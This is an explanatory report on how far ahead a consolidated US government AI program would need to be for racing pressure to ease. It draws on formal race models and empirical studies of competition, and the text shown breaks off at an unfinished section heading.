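# How large a lead a consolidated US AI program would need over outside developers

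## What is the question, and who would remain outside a consolidated program?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other American companies train the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, researchers and computing hardware, and several hope to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every kind of cognitive work. Some proposals would end this competition by merging the leading laboratories into a single program under the US government, often modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One hope is that the laboratories could take more care if they were no longer competing with one another.

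Startups, foreign companies, and developers who publish their models for anyone to use would remain outside a consolidated US program and keep developing AI. The program's ability to slow down for safety would depend on how far ahead of them it was. The question is how large that lead would need to be.

A consolidated program here is a single US government-led project that has absorbed the leading American laboratories. An outside developer, or outsider, is any developer the program has not absorbed. The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

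In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) worked through what such a program would need, without taking a side on whether the government should create it. Her design includes thresholds at which work must stop and a board with legal power to block the training of new models. Both are useful only if the program has time to stop. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had a different purpose when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. It wanted the United States to race to AGI and acquire it.

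The government might be able to consolidate AI development without buying or seizing any company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to compel firms to accept contracts that serve national defense, and to control the distribution of the supplies those contracts need. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could use these powers to reserve the necessary computing hardware for the program, which would effectively ban training frontier models anywhere else in the country. It is disputed whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

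### Where the proposal stands

No consolidated program exists as of December 2026. The administration has announced no plan for one, and its statements suggest it doesn't intend to create one. When the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in November ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The White House has its own Super Intelligence Force, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. The Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, is a partnership between the government and companies that remain separate. Several leading developers have committed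 computing time worth $2.4 billion to it, according to an opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

Federal influence over the laboratories has nonetheless grown. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, describes a "soft nationalization" in which the companies stay private but the government gains early access to their models and more say over their release. Its author judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization (state ownership of the companies) and expects Washington to consider it only after a crisis or after milder controls have failed. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but the author interprets this as contingency planning.

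Officials have shown more interest in taking public stakes in AI companies than in merging them. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). When TIME later asked Trump about such investments, he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, which also relayed a report that Anthropic had held no such talks. The precedent is the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel, which did not include a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits but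 leave the companies competing as before.

Some writers advocate outright nationalization, though not always for safety reasons. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes nationalization and describes such calls as a reaction to every major new technology.

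Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. In October he reportedly described to his staff three ways the development of superintelligence might end, including a merger of the main laboratories, or of their research, in an international consortium, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Such a consortium would leave fewer outsiders than an American program, since it could admit foreign laboratories. Altman reportedly preferred international oversight of separate developers, and told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

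### Why a merger might reduce racing, and where it would stop

Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster or take fewer precautions because a rival might get there first. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. On November 30 it said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals held to comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On the same day Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company has reasons to say that caution set it back. Still, both firms chose to wait while their rivals were free to carry on,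 so a developer can evidently resist racing pressure for a few weeks, though it is much less clear whether it could do so for a year.

A merger would remove the rivals, or at least the nearest ones. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note by Hadshar and Davidson that the research organization Forethought published in 2024 and updated in March 2025, explains how this could help safety. When there are several projects, each has an incentive to develop new capabilities before its competitors do, and that incentive may be strong enough to crowd out work on safety.

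They expect the effect to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one program can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove those benefits along with the harm. The fair comparison is therefore with separate laboratories under decent regulation, and the gain over that might be modest.

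The larger difficulty is competition from developers outside the program. A merger ends rivalry only among the developers it combines, and the remaining pressure to hurry depends mostly on the strongest developer left out. If the government merges the four strongest laboratories and the fifth is one month behind, the program's leaders have nearly as much reason to hurry as the four companies had before. If the fifth is three years behind, they have far less. Weaker outsiders add little pressure, although having more of them makes it more likely that one will turn out to be close.

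### Who would remain outside

The developers outside the program fall into three overlapping groups: American startups, developers of open-weight models, and foreign laboratories. How much each threatens the program's lead depends on its computing hardware (compute), the research it can do on its own, its access to what the program has learned, and its reasons to compete.

American startups are the outside developers Washington could most easily restrain. Most would have to rent their compute, and The Cairo Review points out that frontier AI increasingly depends on a handful of large cloud providers. If the government reserved those providers' hardware for its own program, startups could be left without the compute to train their models. If it did not, startups would have a great advantage in being able to recruit researchers who left the program. Schneier and Sanders propose national laboratories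 that would pay researchers in line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. Some of those who left would presumably join or found competitors, and they would know what had worked inside the program. Startups would also have a financial incentive to compete. Forethought observes that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can split the market and still cover its costs. It also expects a single program to have a weaker incentive to sell access to its best systems, which would leave customers looking for another supplier.

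An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The developer still needs a great deal of compute to train the model, but after publication other people can run it and do further research on it with their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight developers therefore matter even if none of them ever leads, because a startup or a foreign laboratory can begin from the best published model instead of from nothing. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading American companies, though this is a passing remark in an opinion piece, not a measurement. Consolidation might also win these developers new users. The Cairo Review argues that when Washington can delay or restrict access to American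 models, open-weight Chinese ones become more attractive to governments and businesses that want a predictable supply.

No American merger could absorb foreign laboratories, and the Chinese ones figure most in the debate. China's leading developers are private or partly private firms that compete intensely with each other. They have their own research base, which draws on young technical talent and an active open-source community. The Cairo Review argues that their government has less need than Washington to take them over, because it can already steer them through licensing, procurement and the allocation of compute. Forethought allows that China might lack the compute to keep up with a merged American program. Chinese developers nonetheless have the strongest reason to compete, since their government would have a national-security interest in the outcome in addition to the firms' commercial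 interest. The government could also try to steal technology that its companies cannot develop.

Kalash also lists public efforts in other countries, including subsidized computing for domestic developers in India, planned "AI factories" in the European Union and investment by sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf. These efforts matter for the lead because public money can keep a laboratory going when private investors would give up. The three groups are also connected. A Chinese company that publishes its models is both a foreign laboratory and an open-weight developer, and an American startup may build on its work.

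### What counts as a lead

Knowing that one developer is "six months ahead" is not enough to determine how long it could safely stop. Three terms distinguish the quantities involved. The calendar lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The capability gap is how far apart they are on a scale of ability. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

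On a hypothetical capability scale, the program might score 60 points and the best outsider 48, a capability gap of 12 points. If the program passed 48 six months ago, its calendar lead is six months. If the program now halts, the catch-up time for an outsider that gains one point a month is twelve months, twice the calendar lead. An outsider with more compute that gains three points a month would catch up in four months.

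The points are invented, but the pairing of six months with twelve comes from a formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In that model, the follower makes most of its early progress through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge through routes such as publication, copying, hiring or theft. When the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy, and the follower slows as it catches up. Gan took both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They illustrate how the quantities can differ and are not estimates of any real developer's position.

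### The claim to be tested

The case for expecting a consolidated program to slow down is that the United States has less reason to race the further ahead it is, an argument Forethought makes in discussing competition with China. If merging the laboratories and pooling their compute made American development faster, Hadshar and Davidson argue, it could reduce racing overall, a result they call somewhat paradoxical. The United States would build up a larger lead early and could use it to slow down later, between human-level and superintelligent AI, when they think work on safety and governance would be especially valuable.

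This is an argument about incentives, presented without data in a note that describes itself as rough. The note also expresses doubt about the first step, since consolidation might not enlarge the lead at all. It tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *should we nationalize ai development*, weighed the international effects differently, doubting that more racing between nations would outweigh less racing between companies, especially if the government presented the program as a project for all humanity and invited talented people from every country to join.

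Forethought made its claim with China in mind, but the reasoning applies to any outsider that could overtake the program, including a startup or a group building on an open-weight model. Forethought also doesn't specify which kind of lead it means. Catch-up time is the natural reading, since the claimed benefit is time to pause, and a program with a large calendar lead could still have too little catch-up time.

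## Why would a lead reduce the pressure to rush, and how large must it be in theory?

A developer that is far enough ahead can take time over safety and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model of an AI race. It uses no data from real developers, but it calculates exactly how large the lead must be.

### The gap a leader needs

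In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. It also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

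Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how bad it considers a rival's success. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Enmity can also be understood as a tolerance for risk. A team with an enmity of 0.3 values a rival's certain success at 0.7, the same as winning the race itself with a 30 percent risk of disaster, so it would accept up to that much risk to prevent the rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity of at least 0.1. Enmity between companies might be low. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*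 (2021), which reuses the model, notes that being first might not give a company much advantage, and that a disaster could damage the economy all companies depend on.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but if it takes too many, the follower can win by taking fewer. How far the leader can go depends on the follower's options:

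- If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- If the follower tries to win, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
- The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

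The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

For example, if the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. At that level the follower expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it holds back or overtakes, so it has no reason to race. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would expect 0.12 from holding back and almost 0.2 from overtaking, so it would try to overtake. The gap would have to be 0.8 for the leader to take every precaution.

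The lead required for full safety equals the enmity. A lead of 0.2 is enough when enmity is 0.2, but an enmity of 1 requires a lead of 1, which is as much as a team could gain in the race by dropping all its precautions. A smaller lead still lets a team take some precautions, while any lead beyond the required amount adds no further safety.

These are gaps in capability, and the model does not include time. To convert them roughly into time, suppose that full precautions would set a program back by a year compared with taking none. An enmity of 0.8 would then require a lead of a little under ten months. The length of that delay matters as much as enmity does. If full precautions set the program back by two years, the required lead would double.

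Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but the lead a team needs depends on the follower's enmity, since the follower decides whether to race. A consolidated program might therefore need only a small lead over a startup that expected to benefit from the program's success, but it would need a much larger one over a foreign government that saw American success as a grave threat. The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

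### What an incomplete merger changes

To find the overall risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the number of teams grows. If µ and enmity are both 1, the leader's average safety is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the probability of disaster is n/(n + 1).

In this model, the probability of disaster is 5/6, or 83 percent, with five teams and 2/3, or 67 percent, with two. Merging four of five laboratories would therefore lower it by only about 17 percentage points. Merging all five would remove the other 67 points, because a team without rivals has no reason in this model to skip precautions.

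This comparison may be too pessimistic about mergers. The model draws the merged team's capability from the same range as any other team's, so combining four laboratories doesn't make them any stronger than one. If the program were instead as capable as the best of its four members, a case the paper doesn't work out, the paper's formula would give a disaster probability of about 63 percent, only slightly better than 67 percent. The laboratory left outside would still be the strongest of the five in one case out of five, and it would be close behind in many of the others. A merger would help more if pooled staff and hardware made the program much more capable than its best member.

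Lowering enmity can reduce the risk of disaster as much as a merger can. With five teams, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster to 67 percent, about the same as going from five teams to two while enmity stays at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the probability falls to 42 percent. A merger that alarmed the remaining outsiders could lose some of its benefit by raising enmity.

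When µ is high, skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly counts, and the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions. Doubling µ has the same effect on risk as halving enmity.

Several of the model's assumptions favor the leader. The lead can't shrink during the race, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful leader makes everyone safe. Each team also knows exactly how capable the others are, whereas real developers do not.

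### A race that takes time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion to *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops some of these assumptions. Its model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At what Gan calls full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

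Progress accelerates during the takeoff period because installed compute doubles every six months and more capable models make research more productive, up to ten times as productive by the end. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Halving the share of compute used for capability research extends the period only from 18 months to 22.1, because the laboratory has more hardware by the time it reaches each later stage.

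The danger at any moment comes from using a highly capable system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's calibration, a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A laboratory that delays therefore knows more by the time it reaches each dangerous stage, but it is exposed to the danger at that stage for more months. With Gan's numbers, delay usually reduces the total danger, partly because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

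Each laboratory chooses its speed to maximize its expected payoff, which is the product of three terms:

- the probability that no laboratory causes a catastrophe
- a discount for arriving later
- the value of the laboratory's own business, plus a prize for commercial leadership multiplied by its chance of winning that prize.

Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. With Gan's numbers, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. The prize is worth three times the laboratory's other stake.

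Gan expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of danger added up over the period) that a laboratory would require before accepting one more month of delay. For three evenly matched laboratories, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points and discounting for 0.25. Another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If one rule set the same research share for all three laboratories to maximize their joint payoff, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because delaying everyone equally leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

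The table compares the two models for different numbers of developers. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues' model use a value of 1 for both µ and enmity.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues: probability of disaster | Gan: length of takeoff period | Gan: probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 14.6 months | 81% |
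| 5 | 83% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The agreement on 75 percent for three developers is a coincidence. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The row for three laboratories is therefore an input, and the model's result is the effect of removing one of them. The other two then cut capability research from 50 percent of their compute to 11 percent, the takeoff period lengthens by almost ten months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53 percent.

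That improvement is larger than the older model gives for the same change, but the two laboratories would still be far from the pace they would choose together. Under the common rule, three laboratories would take 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe. If they chose separately but speed had no effect on who won the prize, they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent probability of catastrophe.

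These results depend heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the hurdle for three racing laboratories drops from 8.3 percent a month to 1.7 percent. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no contest strength then makes the assumed racing speed a stable outcome. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, so they are not estimates of real risk.

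As in the older model, removing a laboratory doesn't strengthen the others, because each keeps only its own compute. Gan contrasts this with a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources and puts more of it toward speed when it is divided among more developers.

The two models differ on what a careful leader can achieve. In Gan's, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everyone's stake, so a leader that slows down can still suffer from a rival's mistake. If one of three evenly matched laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two only reduce the share of compute they spend on it from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, whereas it would fall to 6 percent if all three almost stopped. Outsiders far behind a consolidated program might be less dangerous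 than these equal rivals while their systems were weaker. Even so, a lead that gives the program time does not make the outsiders careful.

### How much a head start reduces the incentive to hurry

Gan's racing results are for laboratories that are level with one another, and the paper doesn't report how a lead would change the leader's incentives. Its formulas can be used to calculate this. Suppose that one laboratory is on course to finish h months before two rivals that are level with each other. Its chance of winning the prize is:

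p = 1 / (1 + 2e^(−κh))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and κ is the sensitivity of the contest to time, which Gan sets at 0.075 a month. If Π is the prize and B is the laboratory's other stake, with Π = 3B, then arriving one month earlier raises its expected payoff through the contest by approximately:

κΠp(1 − p) / (Πp + B)

The next table applies the two formulas to different head starts. The paper gives the 55 percent chance of winning for a laboratory one year ahead, and the 2.5 percent incentive follows from its analysis of laboratories with no head start. The reductions in the last column are calculated from the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper.

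| Head start | Leader's chance of winning | Gain from arriving a month earlier | Reduction in contest incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% | – |
| 6 months | 44% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 12 months | 55% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 18 months | 66% | 1.7% | 32% |
| 24 months | 75% | 1.3% | 48% |
| 36 months | 88% | 0.6% | 74% |

A six-month lead hardly reduces the incentive to rush, and halving that incentive takes a lead of about two years. The incentive falls slowly at first because an extra month matters most when the outcome is most uncertain. A laboratory level with two rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, and gaining a month adds about 1.7 percentage points. A laboratory one year ahead has a chance close to one half, and gaining a month adds about 1.9 points. Its incentive is lower only because it already expects a larger payoff, which makes the extra points a smaller proportional gain.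 Once it is two or three years ahead, it is so likely to win that another month adds much less.

A two-year lead is very long in this model, because the whole takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. A program that far ahead would finish before its rivals began, but its contest incentive would still be only about a third lower. Leads short enough that the program and its rivals are in the takeoff period at the same time reduce the incentive by less.

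The effect of a lead also depends on the number of close rivals. Against a single rival, head starts of 12, 24 and 36 months reduce the incentive to rush by about 34, 66 and 85 percent, compared with two laboratories that are level. The same lead would therefore reduce the incentive more if a merger left one serious outsider than if it left two.

Competition accounts for only part of the hurdle, because a laboratory three years ahead of two rivals would still discount the future and count only a third of the danger it created. Its hurdle would be about 2.7 percent a month, well below the 8.3 percent for three level laboratories but more than ten times the hurdle under a common rule. A two-year lead gives a hurdle of about 4.6 percent, close to the 5.0 percent that Gan gives for two level laboratories. By this measure, being two years ahead of two rivals reduces the pressure about as much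 as removing one of three level competitors.

These figures depend on an assumed value of κ, which nobody has measured. If κ were twice as high, a 12-month lead would give the same percentage reduction as a 24-month lead does in the table. But the incentive would also start out twice as strong, so a laboratory one year ahead would face about as much pressure from the contest as a laboratory tied with its rivals does under Gan's numbers. The calculation also holds the rivals' speed fixed, although they might respond to falling behind by speeding up or taking more risks.

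The two models reach different conclusions about a lead because they treat luck differently. In the older one, the team with the highest score always wins, so a leader with a large enough gap is completely secure. In Gan's, a laboratory can arrive first and still lose the prize, for instance because customers switch to a later model, so some pressure to rush remains however large the lead. Which model fits a government program better depends on what its leaders believe. A secure lead would let them relax if they believed that reaching the most advanced AI first would settle the outcome permanently, but not if they thought a rival could arrive second and still prevail.

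Gan's model also offers a way to remove the pressure without any lead. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this because they are delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. A consolidated program that relied on secrecy to protect its lead would take the opposite approach.

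### Does rivalry lower quality in practice?

Both models assume that competition makes developers less careful. There is good evidence for this in science, where researchers compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question because its scientists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores the quality of each structure with standard software. Researchers can't inflate these scores, which measure how well a team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

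Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. As a measure of each project's potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using information available beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

Teams raced each other to solve about 6 percent of the low-potential protein structures, and the share was almost 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Teams also finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

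Important proteins may be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for each protein's size and complexity, which reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10 percent. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about publishing first, and only 19 percent of their structures in the sample led to a paper, compared with 83 percent for other teams. As a protein's potential rose, quality fell much more steeply in the ordinary laboratories, whereas difficulty alone should have made it fall just as steeply in both groups. From that difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, a figure they consider conservative.

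They also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some of them, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Among the 309 who responded, those facing a likely competitor expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar patterns in most of the other fields it covered. The projects were imaginary, but the experiment varied competition while holding everything else constant, which the archive data cannot do. The results also suggest that competition affects scientists' speed much more than their willingness to skip checks.

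This evidence supports the premise that rivalry lowers quality, but it provides very little information about the effect of a lead. Structural biology teams usually can't see how far their competitors have got, and Hill and Stein write that "no team can visibly pull ahead". They compare projects with more and less competition, not teams that know they are a year ahead with teams that know they are level. Their theoretical model does predict that scientists will rush more when rivals tend to start close together, because the risk of losing the race in any given month is then higher, but they did not test that prediction separately.

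The stakes are also different. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that races in this field are not winner-take-all, with teams beaten to a result only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Competition lowered quality even though the penalty for losing was fairly small, so developers who expect far more from winning might rush more. On the other hand, AI developers have a reason for caution that biologists don't, because rushing could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including them. Later teams of biologists also repaired most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at an estimated cost of billions of dollars, whereas a developer that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second attempt.

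## Do developers who fall behind take more risks?

Even if a lead allowed a consolidated program to be very careful, an accident at a developer behind it could still harm everyone. The total risk therefore depends on how other developers respond to being behind, as well as how the leader responds to being ahead.

Followers in a technology race could take more risks when they are close enough to catch up, and fewer when they are too far behind. Similarly, a hockey team that is one goal down in the last minutes often swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker, since conceding again would matter little and an equalizer would save the game. A team that is six goals down leaves its goalkeeper in. But the risks followers take in a technology race can also harm people who aren't in it.

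### When a follower gambles and when it gives up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states competing over a technology such as military AI. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. Each state knows its own level and its rival's, and decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait and, if it deploys, how capable a version to use.

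A more capable version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The risk is highest when a state deploys the most capable version it knows how to build, and lower when it holds back by one level. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Subtracting 1 from each of the payoffs Armstrong and colleagues use makes winning worth 0, losing −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster −1.

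A state that waits is betting that it will master the technology before its rival does. That bet is reasonable if the two are level but poor if the state is behind. The table shows the effect in a simplified version of the model, in which a state has one chance to rush and loses if the attempt fails. The numbers are invented, with enmity set at 0.8 and the risk of disaster from rushing at 10 percent.

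| Position | Chance of winning by waiting | Chance of winning by rushing | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from rushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 40% | −0.40 | −0.50 | Wait |
| Moderately behind | 0% | 20% | −0.80 | −0.66 | Rush |
| Far behind | 0% | 1% | −0.80 | −0.81 | Wait |

Only the state that is moderately behind gambles. It will lose if it does nothing, and it regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster, so a 20 percent chance of winning is worth the risk. The state that is far behind has just as much to lose, but rushing would hardly improve its chance of winning.

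In this simplified version, a follower that would otherwise lose should rush if its chance of winning that way exceeds d(1 − e)/e, where d is the risk of disaster and e is enmity. If d is 10 percent, the chance has to exceed 40 percent at an enmity of 0.2, 10 percent at 0.5, and only about 1 percent at 0.9. A hostile follower will therefore keep rushing from much further behind than a friendly one.

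The full model produces the same pattern. Stafford and colleagues find that a follower avoids the risky technology until it catches up if the two states are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. If the states are highly hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners. The shared risk falls when the follower catches up, because it knows more and can achieve the same performance more safely, so under those conditions a moderate gap is more dangerous than a level race.

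A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful. The leader may be able to win by deploying early, before the follower causes a disaster, so it has a reason to accept more risk. A consolidated program in this position would face pressure to hurry despite its lead.

The pattern also holds with three states. Having one leader and two followers is safest when enmity is low or the followers' technology is weak. When enmity is high and the followers' technology is effective, a three-way tie is safer. A merger of the leading laboratories would be meant to produce roughly the first arrangement.

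Safety research can backfire in this model because states may respond to a safer technology by using it more. Suppose that in the simplified version a follower has an enmity of 0.5 and an 8 percent chance of winning by rushing. It holds back if the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If the leader publishes research that cuts the risk to 5 percent, the follower rushes, and the risk from its deployment rises from zero to 5 percent. Research that removed almost all the risk would still help, even if everyone then used the technology.

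Another theoretical paper, *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that when states learn how capable their rivals are, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically to win. Stafford and colleagues also expect a distant follower to be less dangerous, but they are less worried about close rivals. In their model, a level state can wait to learn more and still hope to win safely. That hope is weaker if a rival could gain a decisive advantage at any moment, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small differences in performance greatly affect who wins.

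### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing one other participant's company to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, and the average length was between nine and ten rounds.

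The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round:

- Both received 1 point if they both chose Safe.
- Both received 2 points if they both chose Unsafe.
- If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 points and the Safe player received 0.6.

A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the treatment group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

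Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

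The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Falling behind had a less consistent effect, which depended on what both players had just done. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients in the paper's most detailed regression.

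| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

Falling behind is associated with a statistically significant increase in Unsafe choices only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. Even that result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After rounds in which both chose Unsafe, falling behind is associated with an estimated decrease in Unsafe choices. These rounds were probably more common than rounds in which both chose Safe, since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data show.

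Players who are ahead are also likely to have chosen Unsafe earlier, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of habit. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and do not establish causation.

The game also differs from a real race in ways that matter for this question. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without fear of one. A real developer that causes an accident suffers whether or not it was winning. A setback also harmed only the player responsible, whereas the concern about AI is that one developer's accident could harm everyone. Both players in each pair started level, so the experiment can't show how someone would behave after starting far behind.

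The experiment gives some evidence that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes competitors reckless. Even stronger results would be hard to generalize from individuals playing for a few pounds to a company's board or a national government.

### When rational rivals stop

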